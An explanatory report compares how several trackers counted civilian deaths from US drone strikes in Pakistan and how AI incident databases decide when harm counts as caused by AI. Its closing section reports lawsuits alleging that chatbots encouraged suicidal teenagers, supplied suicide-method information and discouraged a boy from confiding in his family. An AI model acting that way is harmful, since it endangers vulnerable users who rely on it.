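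New America's data produced several estimates of the share of the dead who were civilians. The summary of an early analysis by Bergen and his colleague Katherine Tiedemann said that a quarter of those killed under Obama were civilians, but a post on Duck of Minerva read the full text as showing about a third. IPS's *Report Claims No Pakistani Civilian Deaths from Drones in 2012* put the rate for the whole campaign at 16 per cent by July 2012. The article's figures show that this 16 per cent was everyone whom reliable press accounts had not described as militants. New America had counted 1,870 to 2,873 deaths, and those accounts described 1,577 to 2,402 of the dead as militants.

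A CNN graph published with the same analysis showed zero civilian deaths in 2012. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *CNN expert’s civilian drone death numbers don’t add up* (2012) disputed that figure at length. New America later divided the remaining people into civilians and unknown.

The April 2013 testimony shows how much that division mattered. Bergen took the midpoint of each range, which gave about 282 civilians among 2,662 deaths. Counting every unidentified person as a militant gives a civilian death rate of 10.6 per cent, and counting them all as civilians gives 20 per cent. The reports give no reason to prefer either rate. Three months later Singh used almost the same data without taking midpoints. She divided the lowest civilian figure by the highest total, and the highest civilian figure by the lowest total, and got a range of 8 to 15 per cent.

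The change from a third to a tenth was partly real, since later strikes do seem to have killed fewer civilians. But some of it came from the definitions, and some from New America's corrections, which added more than 100 civilian deaths to its total between September 2012 and April 2013, nearly all from older strikes. Someone comparing an early rate with a late one could not have told how much of the difference was real.

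According to Grut and Shah, none of the trackers presented their estimates as definitive. Other people tended to leave out the caveats when they repeated the numbers. Reporters wrote that a certain share of the dead were civilians, citing a tally that researchers had compiled from earlier news stories. Bergen himself told the senators that 258 to 307 was the "confirmed" number of civilian deaths, although his researchers had confirmed only that newspapers reported them.

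Zenko, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2014, averaged the three private tallies and got 2,878 people killed, 376 of them civilians, or about 13 per cent. Averaging makes sense when several people measure the same thing and their errors tend to cancel out. But the three groups used different rules for deciding who was a civilian, and they took many of their errors from the same newspapers.

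## The Bureau of Investigative Journalism: recording every credible report of a civilian death

The Bureau's total for civilian deaths, 424 to 969, is the highest of the four counts. Its journalists tried to record every credible claim that a strike had killed a civilian, including claims that other sources contradicted. They read more widely than New America's researchers, reexamined old strikes when new evidence came out, and paid researchers in Waziristan to check some reports.

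### Why the Bureau started again

When the Bureau began looking at drone strikes in the summer of 2010, it used the figures that New America and the Long War Journal had already compiled. Chris Woods, who led the work, later wrote for the Bureau that it had no interest in spending the time and money to build its own database. But his team kept finding mistakes in New America's database, which had missed a strike in November 2005 and had the wrong date for another that May. The Bureau pointed these out in February 2011 and Bergen thanked it, but almost 18 months later New America still had not corrected them.

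Other omissions mattered more. New America's entry for the first strike, in June 2004, omitted the two boys who reportedly died in it. New America also left the 2006 attack on the school in Bajaur out of its totals because Pakistan's army might have carried it out. The Bureau was right about Bajaur, and New America must have come to agree, because its final figures include at least 87 civilian deaths for 2006.

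Official secrecy was the other reason the journalists built their own record from scratch, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *About the Drones team*. They published the record in August 2011, and it covered 291 strikes. Dawn quoted a senior US official who called the numbers "way off the mark".

### Sources and revisions

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism used any source it found credible, while New America kept to a fixed list of outlets. The Bureau's *Our methodology* lists dozens of sources, including Pakistani newspapers and broadcasters, some in Urdu. Its staff also used leaked US intelligence reports, diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks, leaked files from Pakistan's tribal administration, and other researchers' field work. Relatives and witnesses swore statements for a case in London's High Court about the many civilians killed in March 2011, and the Bureau added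 their evidence to its entry on those deaths.

Such a wide pool of reports includes bad ones, and the Bureau had to decide which to reject. It stopped using casualty figures from the Pakistan Observer, a newspaper it had cited in 2011 for villagers' claims that everyone killed in one strike was a civilian. It also refused to count dozens of strikes in Somalia reported by the Iranian broadcaster Press TV, which alleged as many as 1,500 civilian deaths. The Bureau investigated and found that Press TV had made the strikes up. These were sensible judgements, but another team with the same reports might have made different ones.

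The Bureau also kept revising its entries, sometimes years after a strike. In February 2012 the Associated Press reported that a strike in August 2010 had killed seven civilians alongside seven Taliban. The Bureau changed its record, but in July 2012 New America's entry still listed 7 to 13 militants killed. Some revisions made the victims harder to classify. Early reports of one attack in 2009 described the dead as militants, women and children, but the Bureau later learned that the target was probably a Taliban camp that trained children as suicide bombers. If the death toll changed as the wounded died or rescuers finished digging, the Bureau replaced the earlier figure with the later one.

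### The 0-X rule

If several credible sources agreed that a strike had killed four civilians, the Bureau entered four. If only one source reported the four deaths, or other sources said that the dead were militants, it entered a range of zero to four. The Bureau called this the 0-X formula, where X was the highest number of civilian deaths that any credible source had reported.

Many reports said that "people", "local tribesmen" or "family members" had died, without using the word "civilian". New America treated "people" and "tribesmen" as neutral, but the Bureau took such words as a sign that some of the dead might be civilians. It did so because field researchers had often found civilians among the dead in strikes that the press first described this way.

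The Bureau's published method is inconsistent about what to do next. In one passage, staff are supposed to add a note, "Possible reported civilian casualties", and leave the count unchanged. In another, they are supposed to enter these deaths as 0-X. A reader therefore cannot tell from the method whether five dead "tribesmen" would have added five or nothing to the upper total. The Bureau rewrote the page several times between 2012 and 2020, which may explain the inconsistency.

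At the end of June 2012, the Bureau had recorded 482 to 832 civilian deaths in Pakistan. Four strikes in July killed 38 to 53 people, of whom zero to 20 were reportedly civilians (Serle and Woods, 2012), so the range became 482 to 852. Every disputed strike widens the range in this way, because it adds nothing to the lower total and adds the highest reported number of civilian deaths to the upper one, where it stays until someone settles the dispute.

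The lower total therefore assumes that every disputed report was false, and the upper total assumes that the worst version of every one was true, neither of which is likely. One poor report can also add a lot to the upper total. Airwars' *Civilian Casualty Archive*, which still uses these ranges, lists zero to 20 civilian deaths for a strike on 31 October 2008, based on a single source that cited no evidence.

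Perhaps for that reason, the Bureau's own charts showed only the minimum. Disputed reports add nothing to that minimum of 424, so the 0-X rule cannot explain why it is higher than New America's maximum of 303. The difference must come mainly from the Bureau's wider reading, its later revisions and its decisions about whom to believe.

Even the minimum count could fall. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A picture of war* (September 2012) gave a minimum of 474 civilian deaths and a maximum of 881. Strikes continued for more than five years after that, and the final maximum is 88 higher, yet the final minimum is 50 lower. The Bureau probably moved some deaths from settled to disputed as it learned more, and it certainly did so for one strike in May 2012.

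The Bureau never kept a count of militants. It agreed with the Columbia researchers that the word was politically loaded and had no accepted legal definition. It wrote "alleged militants" in its accounts of individual strikes, and thought that most of the dead fell into this group. But it could name fewer than a third of the more than 3,000 people killed in all the countries it covered. It published the number of civilians killed and the total number of dead, and left the rest unlabelled. Many readers probably subtracted one number from the other, and so counted everyone not reported as a civilian as a militant.

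### Checking reports on the ground

The Bureau carried out three field investigations in Pakistan. In the first, it found the 45 civilian deaths that contradicted John Brennan's claim of zero. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Get the data* (2011) describes each of the ten strikes. The total is cautious. At Datta Khel, where reports put the civilian dead at 19 to 30, the Bureau counted the 19 people it could name. After a strike on a car in November 2010, it counted only Sanaullah, a 17-year-old engineering student whose burnt identity card survived. His three companions also died, but the researchers could not identify them.

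Some of the deaths had not appeared in the first news reports. In October 2010 local intelligence officers described a strike on a house as a success. A Pakistani lawyer later discovered that shrapnel had killed Naeem Ullah, a ten-year-old boy in the house next door.

The researchers also lowered some reported death tolls. The BBC and many others reported that a strike at Spinwan in April 2011 had killed about 25 people, including at least three women and four or five children. The Bureau's researchers found that it had killed six people: five suspected militants and a 12-year-old boy called Arif.

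The Bureau's work had weaknesses. It could not fully corroborate the photographs it used from a local journalist working with the legal charity Reprieve. Five of the 19 people it named at Datta Khel belonged to an armed tribal police force run by the government, and not everyone would call them civilians. The Bureau also listed 15 more strikes with at least 65 reported civilian deaths, but kept them separate because the reports were disputed or came from one source. The White House declined to comment. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *In Video* (2011) includes the official reply that assertions of civilian deaths were wrong and that the United States had the most accurate information.

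A later investigation is better evidence that the Bureau was willing to contradict dramatic stories. In the summer of 2012, news outlets reported seven attacks on worshippers, mourners or people rescuing the victims of an earlier missile. The Bureau asked Mushtaq Yusufzai, a reporter in Peshawar, to check them. According to the Bureau's *Get the Data* (2013), he confirmed four attacks on rescuers but found no evidence for two others. Agence France-Presse, Xinhua and The News had all reported a strike on rescuers at a destroyed building on 14 June. Yusufzai found that the building was still standing and that one man had died while asleep on the roof. New America's two-source rule would not have caught the mistake, because three outlets had reported it.

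Yusufzai's own sources included villagers, officials and the Taliban. He could compare their accounts, but he still depended on people with an interest in what he wrote.

### Naming the Dead

The Bureau also tried to identify the victims through its *Naming the Dead* project, which had identified more than 550 people when it published its method. Staff listed each name with its sources and classed the person as a militant, a civilian or unknown. Names were so hard to get that staff accepted them from a single source, though they required more than one source for a strike.

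The Bureau recorded women as civilians unless there was some sign they had worked for an armed group. One exception was Raquel Burgos Garcia, whom it classed as unknown. She was a Spanish woman married to a senior member of al-Qaeda, and she may have carried messages for the group.

The staff translated the basic facts about each person into Urdu so that as many readers as possible, especially in Pakistan, could identify the dead. This was difficult because Urdu has no standard word for "civilian". The usual choices mean "non-army", "innocent" or "ordinary citizen", and the Bureau chose the last. Some names had also changed between Pashto and English. The translators suspected that "Mohammed Sheen", listed among the dead at Datta Khel, might be "Mohammed Sh", the start of a name given over a bad telephone line.

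The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Drone strikes* list acknowledges that for many strikes the Bureau had nothing to publish about any of the dead. The people it could name were probably not typical of those killed. Armed groups announced the deaths of their commanders and some families went to court, but few reporters had any reason to learn the name of a young fighter or a labourer.

### The dispute with Peter Bergen

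In July 2012 Bergen defended his claim that drones had killed no civilians in Pakistan that year. In *Civilian casualties plummet in drone strikes*, Bergen and Rowland (2012) put the civilian death rate "at or close to zero" and attributed this to smaller missiles, longer surveillance and closer oversight. The Bureau had recorded three to 24 civilian deaths, and they replied that the upper figure came partly from an unnamed "unreliable Pakistani news outlet" and partly from a local Taliban commander who contradicted all other reports.

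Woods answered by comparing the two databases on the strikes of 9 February and 24 May. The last row of this table gives the Bureau's final entries, from the pages that Airwars preserved.

| | 9 February 2012 | 24 May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| New America, July 2012 | 3–5 militants | 10 militants |
| The Bureau, July 2012 | 0–2 civilians | 3–8 civilians |
| The Bureau, final entry | 0–3 civilians | 0–8 civilians |

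The strike on 9 February killed Badar Mansoor, a Pakistani Taliban commander close to al-Qaeda. A Taliban commander told Reuters that Mansoor's wife and two other relatives had died with him. Bergen had good reason to distrust this source, but he was wrong that nobody else supported the commander's account. The News reported that Mansoor's wife and children were among those killed or injured, and the Bureau's final entry also cites Pakistani security officials for its civilian figures. But an al-Qaeda statement mourning Mansoor mentioned only a wounded wife or sister-in-law, and al-Qaeda would have had little reason to omit a relative's death.

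So nobody outside the area could tell whether a civilian had died, and a range of zero to two recorded that fairly. Woods wrote of the strike, "What cannot be stated is that no civilians died." Bergen's criticism of the source applied only to the upper figure, because the Taliban commander's claim had not raised the Bureau's minimum.

Later evidence about the 24 May strike favoured Bergen. New America, using four reports, recorded ten militants killed in a compound. The Bureau used 17 sources, including several reports that a mosque was hit. Dawn reported three worshippers killed there, "believed to be Central Asians", and Channel 4 News said that most of the 12 dead were villagers. But when Amnesty International investigated, it counted eight dead, four Taliban and four foreign fighters. Yusufzai confirmed that missiles had hit the mosque and then the rescuers, but he found no evidence of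 civilian deaths. The Bureau cut its minimum count of civilian deaths from three to zero and left the maximum at eight.

After that change, none of the Bureau's entries from January to mid-June 2012 had a minimum above zero, so Bergen's "close to zero" may have been about right for those months. But he reached it by leaving out credible reports, and the graph showed a firm zero where the evidence was uncertain. His estimate also did not hold for the whole year, for which New America later counted five civilian deaths and the Bureau's final figure was 13 to 63.

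Each side also made a weak statistical argument. In the ten strikes the Associated Press had investigated, 56 of the 194 dead were civilians, 38 of them killed at Datta Khel. Bergen and Rowland said that the civilian share fell to 9 per cent without Datta Khel. They must have subtracted the 38 from the civilian deaths but not from the total, because subtracting them from both gives about 12 per cent. Woods complained that New America's count of all deaths was about 400 below the CIA's own, but he was using New America's minimum, 1,870. Its maximum, 2,873, was well above the CIA's number.

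They disagreed less about the trend. Two weeks before Bergen's article, Serle and Woods had reported that civilian deaths were at their lowest since Obama took office, having fallen from between 62 and 103 in the first half of 2011 to between 3 and 24 in the first half of 2012.

### What Airwars changed

When Airwars took over the monitoring in 2019, it began converting the Bureau's records to its own method. It keeps the old pages as a historical record but treats its own assessments as replacing them. Airwars lists 462 incidents in Pakistan, compared with the Bureau's 430 strikes. Some of the additional incidents are possible strikes that the Bureau described but left out of its totals.

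The largest change is that Airwars counts "military actors" killed, which is close to the count of militants that the Bureau refused to keep. It does this even when nobody knows who the dead were. Most reports of a strike on 26 March 2009 said only that up to five "people" had died. Airwars recorded this as zero to five civilians and zero to five military actors, so the same deaths can be counted twice, which New America's "unknown" column prevented.

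Airwars also grades the evidence of civilian harm, from "confirmed" through "fair", "weak" and "contested" to "discounted". The Bureau published its ranges without such grades, so a maximum based on one vague report looked the same as one based on a careful investigation.

Airwars's pages on the 24 May strike and Mansoor's death were last updated on 7 May 2026, but both still use the Bureau's text. Other pages updated that day differ from the Bureau's versions. For a strike on 10 January 2012, the Bureau recorded one to four deaths and two people injured, a woman and a child. Airwars now lists one to six militants killed and "many" civilians injured.

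Airwars treats the Bureau's field work as one source among several. In one entry, it contrasts the findings of the Associated Press investigation with the names of five dead civilians that the Bureau's researchers collected. The researchers found that the strike at Spinwan killed six people, but Airwars gives up to 26 dead, including as many as nine women and children. Those are the press figures from April 2011, which the researchers rejected three months later.

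## Who counts as a civilian when the dead are unidentified

Anyone counting the people killed by drone strikes had to classify many about whom reporters had learned almost nothing. The press sorted the dead into "militants" and "civilians", and private tallies mostly did the same. Neither word had an agreed definition, and for most of the dead there was too little evidence to apply one. The counts therefore depended heavily on the default category, the one researchers used when the evidence did not show whether someone was a militant or a civilian.

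### What "militant" means

Grut and Shah went through the press reports for 2011 and found that reporters generally called a dead man a militant if someone alleged a link to an armed group, and a civilian if nobody did. US officials used both words without defining them. Grut and Shah thought the words were more accurately read as moral categories, for people who should and should not be killed.

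Under the law of war, combatants in a war between states are essentially the members of the armed forces. Everyone else is a civilian, and soldiers may not attack civilians. A similar customary rule covers wars between a state and an armed group. But a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses this protection while doing so. As Singh points out, "militant" matches none of these categories, and calling a dead man a civilian does not settle whether the attack on him was lawful.

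A farmer might plant a roadside bomb on Monday and go back to his fields on Tuesday. On one common reading of the law, he is a civilian on both days, but soldiers may attack him only on Monday. A newspaper would probably call him a militant on both days. Lawyers disagree about how long his part in the fighting lasts, and about when regular work for an armed group gives him a "continuous combat function", which would make him a lawful target even at home.

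People who help an armed group are harder still to classify. A government may decide it can attack a man who brings supplies to fighters, while his neighbours say he brought food or medicine, or had no choice. Officials may treat attendance at a meeting with militants as evidence of membership, when the local people there were trying to negotiate peace.

Even unusually full coverage could leave it unclear whether the dead were civilians. After a strike at Barmal, in South Waziristan, on 12 July 2011, anonymous officials said that the dead were militants. Pakistan Today reported that they were five "youngsters" who were "associated" with the Haqqani network, and named three of them. A university teacher told an Urdu newspaper that one was an innocent student who devoted all his time to his studies. Grut and Shah could not tell whether the five were adults or what "associated" meant. They counted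 all five as militants because they did not consider the teacher's praise a report that the student was a civilian.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism tried to show how strong the evidence was for each person it could name. It called someone a member of a particular group if he or the group had said so, or if three independent types of source agreed. It called anyone else whom reports linked to an armed group an "alleged militant".

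### Few of the dead have names

By October 2014 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found names for 704 of the 2,379 people killed in the first 400 strikes, according to Reason's *We Still Have Little Idea Who We've Been Killing with Drones*. Reports linked 295 of the 704 to an armed group, including 84 to al-Qaeda. The Bureau's *Only 4% of drone victims in Pakistan named as al Qaeda members* (2014) used the figure of 84 to question a claim by John Kerry, then US secretary of state, that the United States fired only at "confirmed terrorist targets at the highest level". The challenge is fair, since outsiders usually learn the names of senior terrorists. But the 4 per cent is not an estimate of al-Qaeda's share of the dead, because nobody knows who most of the others were.

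People with no reported link to an armed group would make up 17 per cent of the dead if a researcher counted all 1,675 unnamed people as militants, and 88 per cent if the researcher counted them as civilians. Neither rule is sensible, because press reports contained some information, much of it poor, about people they did not name.

Grut and Shah graded this information for 2011. They called an identification strong if a report named the person or an independent investigation on the ground confirmed the person's status. They called it weak if it came from only one source, counting any number of anonymous officials as one. They had strong identifications for 56 of the 72 people in their minimum count of civilians (78 per cent) and 105 of the 330 in their minimum count of militants (32 per cent). Measured against their maximum counts, the shares fall to 36 per cent for civilians and 18 per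 cent for militants.

Anonymous officials were the only source for 100 to 219 of the reported militants. For 36 to 71 of those, the reports contained no identifying information except the claim that they were militants. In that year, at least, the label "militant" had less evidence behind it than "civilian", yet reporters and people compiling tallies tended to use it by default.

### The rule on military-age men

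In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the US government used a method that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after they had died (quoted in ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*). The Times suggested that this helped explain why official counts of civilian deaths were so low. Some CIA officials disliked the method, and one told the Times that "they count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are" (reprinted in The Intercept's *Media Outlets Continue to Describe Unknown Drone Victims as Militants*, 2014).

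US military doctrine does not define "military-age male", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*. In parts of Afghanistan, soldiers could require a biometric scan of every "fighting-age" male, which meant anyone between 15 and 70. That range would include boys whom the Bureau counted as children.

The White House declined to comment on the record. An official who spoke anonymously told ProPublica that the Times report was "not wrong", but described a narrower rule. Under this rule, the government assumed that all men of fighting age in a house were involved if it knew that people there were making explosives or planning an attack. The official argued that such groups were too paranoid to let in anyone they did not trust, but acknowledged that the government did not always know who everyone was at a site it had targeted.

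The argument about paranoia is somewhat persuasive for a bomb workshop, but much less so for a restaurant or a family compound, where people have other reasons to be. The rule is also a poor check on "signature strikes", which Bergen described to the Senate as attacks based on a group's suspicious behaviour, without identifying particular militants. If analysts then classify the dead by the same behaviour, they count the victims of a mistaken attack as combatants, and no one can detect the mistake from the count.

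In a footnote to its 2016 release, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied that the government treated all military-age men near a target as combatants, and said that such men could be non-combatants. The release's rule of counting doubtful deaths as non-combatant is consistent with that denial.

Both accounts could be accurate, although this one seems to contradict the Times. The Office denied only a rule covering every man near a target. That denial is compatible with the assumption the official described to ProPublica about men inside a house with a known plot. The government may also have changed its practice after 2012, since the Office said its review methods had evolved. And a rule for doubtful deaths means little without a standard for how much evidence removes the doubt. If an analyst may treat a man's presence in a suspect compound as enough, very few deaths will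 be doubtful and therefore counted as non-combatant.

Bergen told the senators that New America did not use the government's definition. But most press reports relied on anonymous Pakistani officials, and nobody outside knew what definition those officials were using or how they had checked whether the dead met it.

### One strike under each rule

The table compares the counting rules by showing how each count would record the deaths from an invented strike. A missile hits a house and kills ten men. Three outlets, all quoting anonymous officials, report ten dead militants. A fourth reports ten dead "people". A fifth quotes a relative who names four of the men and says they were civilians. A dash in the table means the count has no such category.

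| Rule | Militants or combatants | Civilians or non-combatants | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| New America, published rule | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| New America, as Bergen summarised it in 2013 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Long War Journal (probably) | 10 | 0 | – |
| The Bureau, strike database | – | 0–4 | – |
| The Bureau, list of names (the four named men only) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Grut and Shah | 6–10 | 0–4 | – |
| US government, as the New York Times reported in 2012 | 10 | 0 | – |
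| US government, 2016 text, with no intelligence on the four | 6 | 4 | – |

Under New America's published rule, the four named men count as unknown because one outlet calls them civilians and most do not. Under the shorter version Bergen gave the senators, two reports of "militants" are enough, so all ten men would count as militants. Researchers who found the reports too contradictory could also have entered all ten as unknown, and in all three cases the civilian count would be zero.

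Most of the available reports describe the dead as "militants", so Bill Roggio of the Long War Journal would probably have recorded all ten as militants. If he had trusted the fifth outlet more, he would have recorded six militants and four civilians.

Under the 0-X rule, the Bureau's strike database would show zero to four civilians. The upper figure could be ten if the staff took the word "people" as a hint that everyone in the house might have been a civilian. The Bureau's list of names would class the same four men as "unknown", the status it gave to anyone about whom reports conflicted.

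Grut and Shah would enter the four disputed men in both the civilian and militant columns, while keeping the total at ten. They would also grade the evidence, which is where their method differs most from New America's. The evidence that the four were civilians is strong because they are named. The three reports of militants count as a single weak source because they all come from anonymous officials. This grading seems right. A relative may lie, or may not know what the men did away from home, but someone could check a claim about four named people.

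Under the government's 2016 rule, the agencies should have counted the four men as non-combatants if they had no intelligence on them. That would have been a higher minimum than any private tally would have recorded. Yet the government's total was the lowest of the four counts, so analysts must have believed, almost every time, that they had enough evidence to call the dead combatants. Over seven years they counted at most 116 people as non-combatants, including everyone they knew to be a bystander, and at least 2,372 as combatants. The agencies had far better sources than any newspaper, but they would have needed extraordinarily good intelligence to justify that much confidence about people whose names they did not always know.

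Cases like the invented one have occurred. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes a strike on a vehicle that killed Saeedur Rahman, a local chromite dealer, and others. Five months later, in March 2012, Noor Magul, a 64-year-old farmer, told the New York Times that three of the other dead men were his relatives. He named them and said that they had worked in a chromite mine and were not militants. A researcher who relied on the first reports would not have had his account.

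Charli Carpenter suggested counting the unidentified dead as civilians by default. Her example, on the blog Duck of Minerva, was a strike on 31 December 2009. CNN reported two dead and said it was unclear whether they were militants. Agence France-Presse reported three dead militants whose identities were not yet known. New America recorded two to five dead from al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Carpenter thought New America should at least have listed them as unknown, and that counting them as civilians would have been more consistent with humanitarian law. Article 50(1) of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when that person's status is in doubt.

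Under her legal default, a researcher would count at least four civilians in the invented strike, and ten if they did not believe the officials. But the article is meant to make soldiers hold their fire when they are unsure whether someone is a civilian, and a researcher who applies it to the dead will overcount civilians whenever some of the doubtful cases were fighters. The result is still worth knowing as the number of people whose deaths the attacker has not justified, rather than the number of civilians killed.

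### What the default does to the real totals

In the final data that Giacomello and Martinelli compiled, New America's unidentified dead are enough to account for the gap between its civilian total and the Bureau's. But they cannot explain the difference in every year. The table that Bergen gave the Senate in 2013 lists 16 to 21 civilians and 38 to 50 unknown for 2010, or at most 71 together. Three months later, Singh recorded the Bureau's civilian range for 2010 as 84 to 193, so even its minimum was higher than 71. In that year, the busiest of the campaign, New America must have either missed some deaths that the Bureau counted as civilian or classed those people as militants.

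New America's revision of its 2011 figures shows the effect of classification almost in isolation. In mid-2012, Grut and Shah found that New America counted three to nine civilians among 366 to 599 dead. That range cannot have included the 19 or more civilians who died at Datta Khel in March 2011. Grut and Shah sent New America their findings, and by April 2013 it listed 56 to 64 civilians among 367 to 600 dead. Both ends of the range for total deaths had risen by one, while the minimum number of civilians had risen by 53.

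In its first reports, New America calculated the civilian share by subtraction. In *Revenge of the Drones*, Bergen and Tiedemann (2009) estimated that strikes since 2006 had killed 750 to 1,000 people, and found that reliable press reports described 500 to 700 of them as militants. They counted the rest as civilians, for a total of 250 to 320 civilian deaths, or 31 to 33 per cent. New America's paper of early 2010 used the same method (as reported in Raw Story 2010). It counted 834 to 1,216 dead and 549 to 849 reported militants, and concluded that "the true civilian fatality rate" was about 32 per cent. That rate was correct only if everyone the press did not call a militant was a civilian.

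Critics accused New America of opposite mistakes. Carpenter objected that it recorded people whose status was unclear as militants. Fricker, Plaw and Williams objected in *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA's Predator Drone Campaign* (Terrorism Monitor, 2010) that it seemed to assume everyone else was a civilian. Both criticisms were fair. New America's staff sometimes coded unclear cases as militants when they entered a strike, then counted everyone left over as a civilian when they calculated the civilian share. The first practice lowers that share and the second raises it, but there is no reason to think the errors cancelled out.

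By June 2010, Fricker, Plaw and Williams had counted 1,372 dead in their own database, of whom 1,098 were suspected militants, 68 were civilians and 206 were "unknown". They presumed that women and children under 13 were civilians, but made no such presumption about older boys. Their civilian share was 5 per cent, compared with New America's 32 per cent. If they had counted the unknowns as civilians, it would have been 20 per cent. Leaving the unknowns out of the civilian count therefore accounts for a little over half of the difference. The rest must come from which reports each team used, how it read them and the slightly different periods covered.

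### A list of named fighters in Gaza

In August 2025 reporters at the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call applied the same subtraction to the war in Gaza, using figures from a classified Israeli military intelligence database. According to the Irish Examiner's *Revealed* (2025), the database named 8,900 members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad whom intelligence officials considered dead or "probably dead" by May 2025. Middle East Eye's *Israeli military's own data suggests 83 percent of Gaza killings are civilians* (2025) gives the total death toll at that time as at least 53,000. The named fighters were about 17 per cent of that total, and the reporters treated the other 83 per cent as civilians.

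The Israeli military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect, without specifying which ones. Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* (2025) quotes a retired Israeli general who saw "absolutely no connection" between the announced numbers and what was actually happening.

A man in Gaza counted as a civilian unless the army had him on its list. This is the reverse of the default that the Times described in 2012, under which a man in a strike zone in Pakistan reportedly counted as a combatant until intelligence proved otherwise. The evidence for calling someone a fighter was also better in Gaza than in most press reports from Waziristan. A source told +972 Magazine that the database held a specific piece of intelligence for every operative the army was sure it had killed.

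But the army could list only the people it could name. A recent recruit unknown to Israeli intelligence, or a fighter whose death it never learned of, would count as a civilian. If the army had missed one fighter for every one it listed, the civilian share would fall from 83 to 66 per cent. The share would fall below half only if the army had missed about 17,600 fighters, almost twice as many as it had listed. The 83 per cent figure is therefore sensitive to missed fighters, but the finding that most of the dead were civilians is much less so.

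+972 Magazine's headline gave the civilian share as "at least 83%", while Arab News reported that it "could be as high as 83%". The correct description depends on which errors were larger. The figure would be too high if fighters were missing from the list, and too low if the death toll left out many civilians or if some of the people listed as "probably dead" were still alive.

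## When a death or injury counts as caused by AI

Disputes over the drone tallies were mainly about who the dead were. When someone dies after months of talking to a chatbot, or in an air strike that software helped to plan, the person's identity may be certain, and the dispute is about what the AI contributed. Most deaths have several causes, so a count of deaths "caused by AI" needs a rule for how much the AI must have contributed and a default category for cases where nobody can tell.

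### What three databases call an incident

Human editors run the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, in a specific event, in which an AI system is "implicated". To judge whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without it, which lawyers call a but-for test. The AI need not be the only or main cause, and the editors do not rule on whether the allegations are true.

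The words "in substantially the same way" make the test easier to pass than it looks. An editor could still record the death of a man who would probably have died anyway, but later or in different circumstances. That is reasonable for a database meant to help people prevent similar events, but it means that not all the recorded deaths would otherwise have been avoided.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that covers far more news with far less human judgement. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. If the harm is only plausible, the event is a "hazard". A news service groups articles into events, and OpenAI's models then label each event and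 each article. If the articles' labels differ, the event gets the most common one.

The definition requires actual harm, but the models often label events as incidents when harm is only alleged. On 1 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a lawsuit by American parents who said that Google's Gemini was damaging their children's education. The model labelled it an incident because the parents claimed harm.

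According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes 1,600 records from the AI Incident Database, rather than collecting its own cases, and uses a language model to sort them by cause, type of harm and severity. Under "cause", the model records the main cause given in the reports, which may not be the one investigators would find.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
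|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm in a specific event | Actual harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) | Records from the AI Incident Database |
| What the AI must have done | Made a difference to how the harm happened | Led to the harm, directly or indirectly | No separate test |
| Who decides | Human editors | AI models reading the news | An AI model sorts records that editors accepted |
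| Size | Newest record numbered 1828 in November 2026 | About 19,565 entries in December 2026 | 1,600 records |

The OECD's total is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's newest record number, which only approximates that database's total because editors merge duplicates. One reason for the difference is that the OECD's total includes hazards, and a warning can count as a hazard. For example, on 2 December the OECD's monitor listed Elon Musk's remarks that AI might drive humanity extinct, with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm.

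The OECD's models also add entries much faster than the editors of the AI Incident Database do. The OECD total was about 18,935 when the newest entry dated from 10 November, up some 630 in about three weeks. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database's editors added 148 records from May to July. At its November pace, the OECD monitor would add that many in under a week.

Neither total measures how much harm AI does. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the database is not a census and over-represents rich countries, famous companies and English-language news. The OECD describes its monitor as tracking "media discourse", which seems right.

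Experts who read the same reports can disagree about how severe the harm was. In a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several AI models matched the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, which is a low standard.

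### Deaths after long conversations with a chatbot

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months talking to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that he had become dependent on it, and that in their last exchange it urged him to "come home". The company argued that the US constitution protected its chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss most of the case on that ground. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

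Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. They alleged that over several months ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help write a note. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that no one intervened.

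OpenAI denied in its court filing that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

Both sides could be right about the facts. A boy might have been at high risk before he opened the app, and might still have avoided harm if the conversations hadn't happened. A hundred suggestions to seek help are evidence that the safeguards worked some of the time, but they don't show how the other messages affected him.

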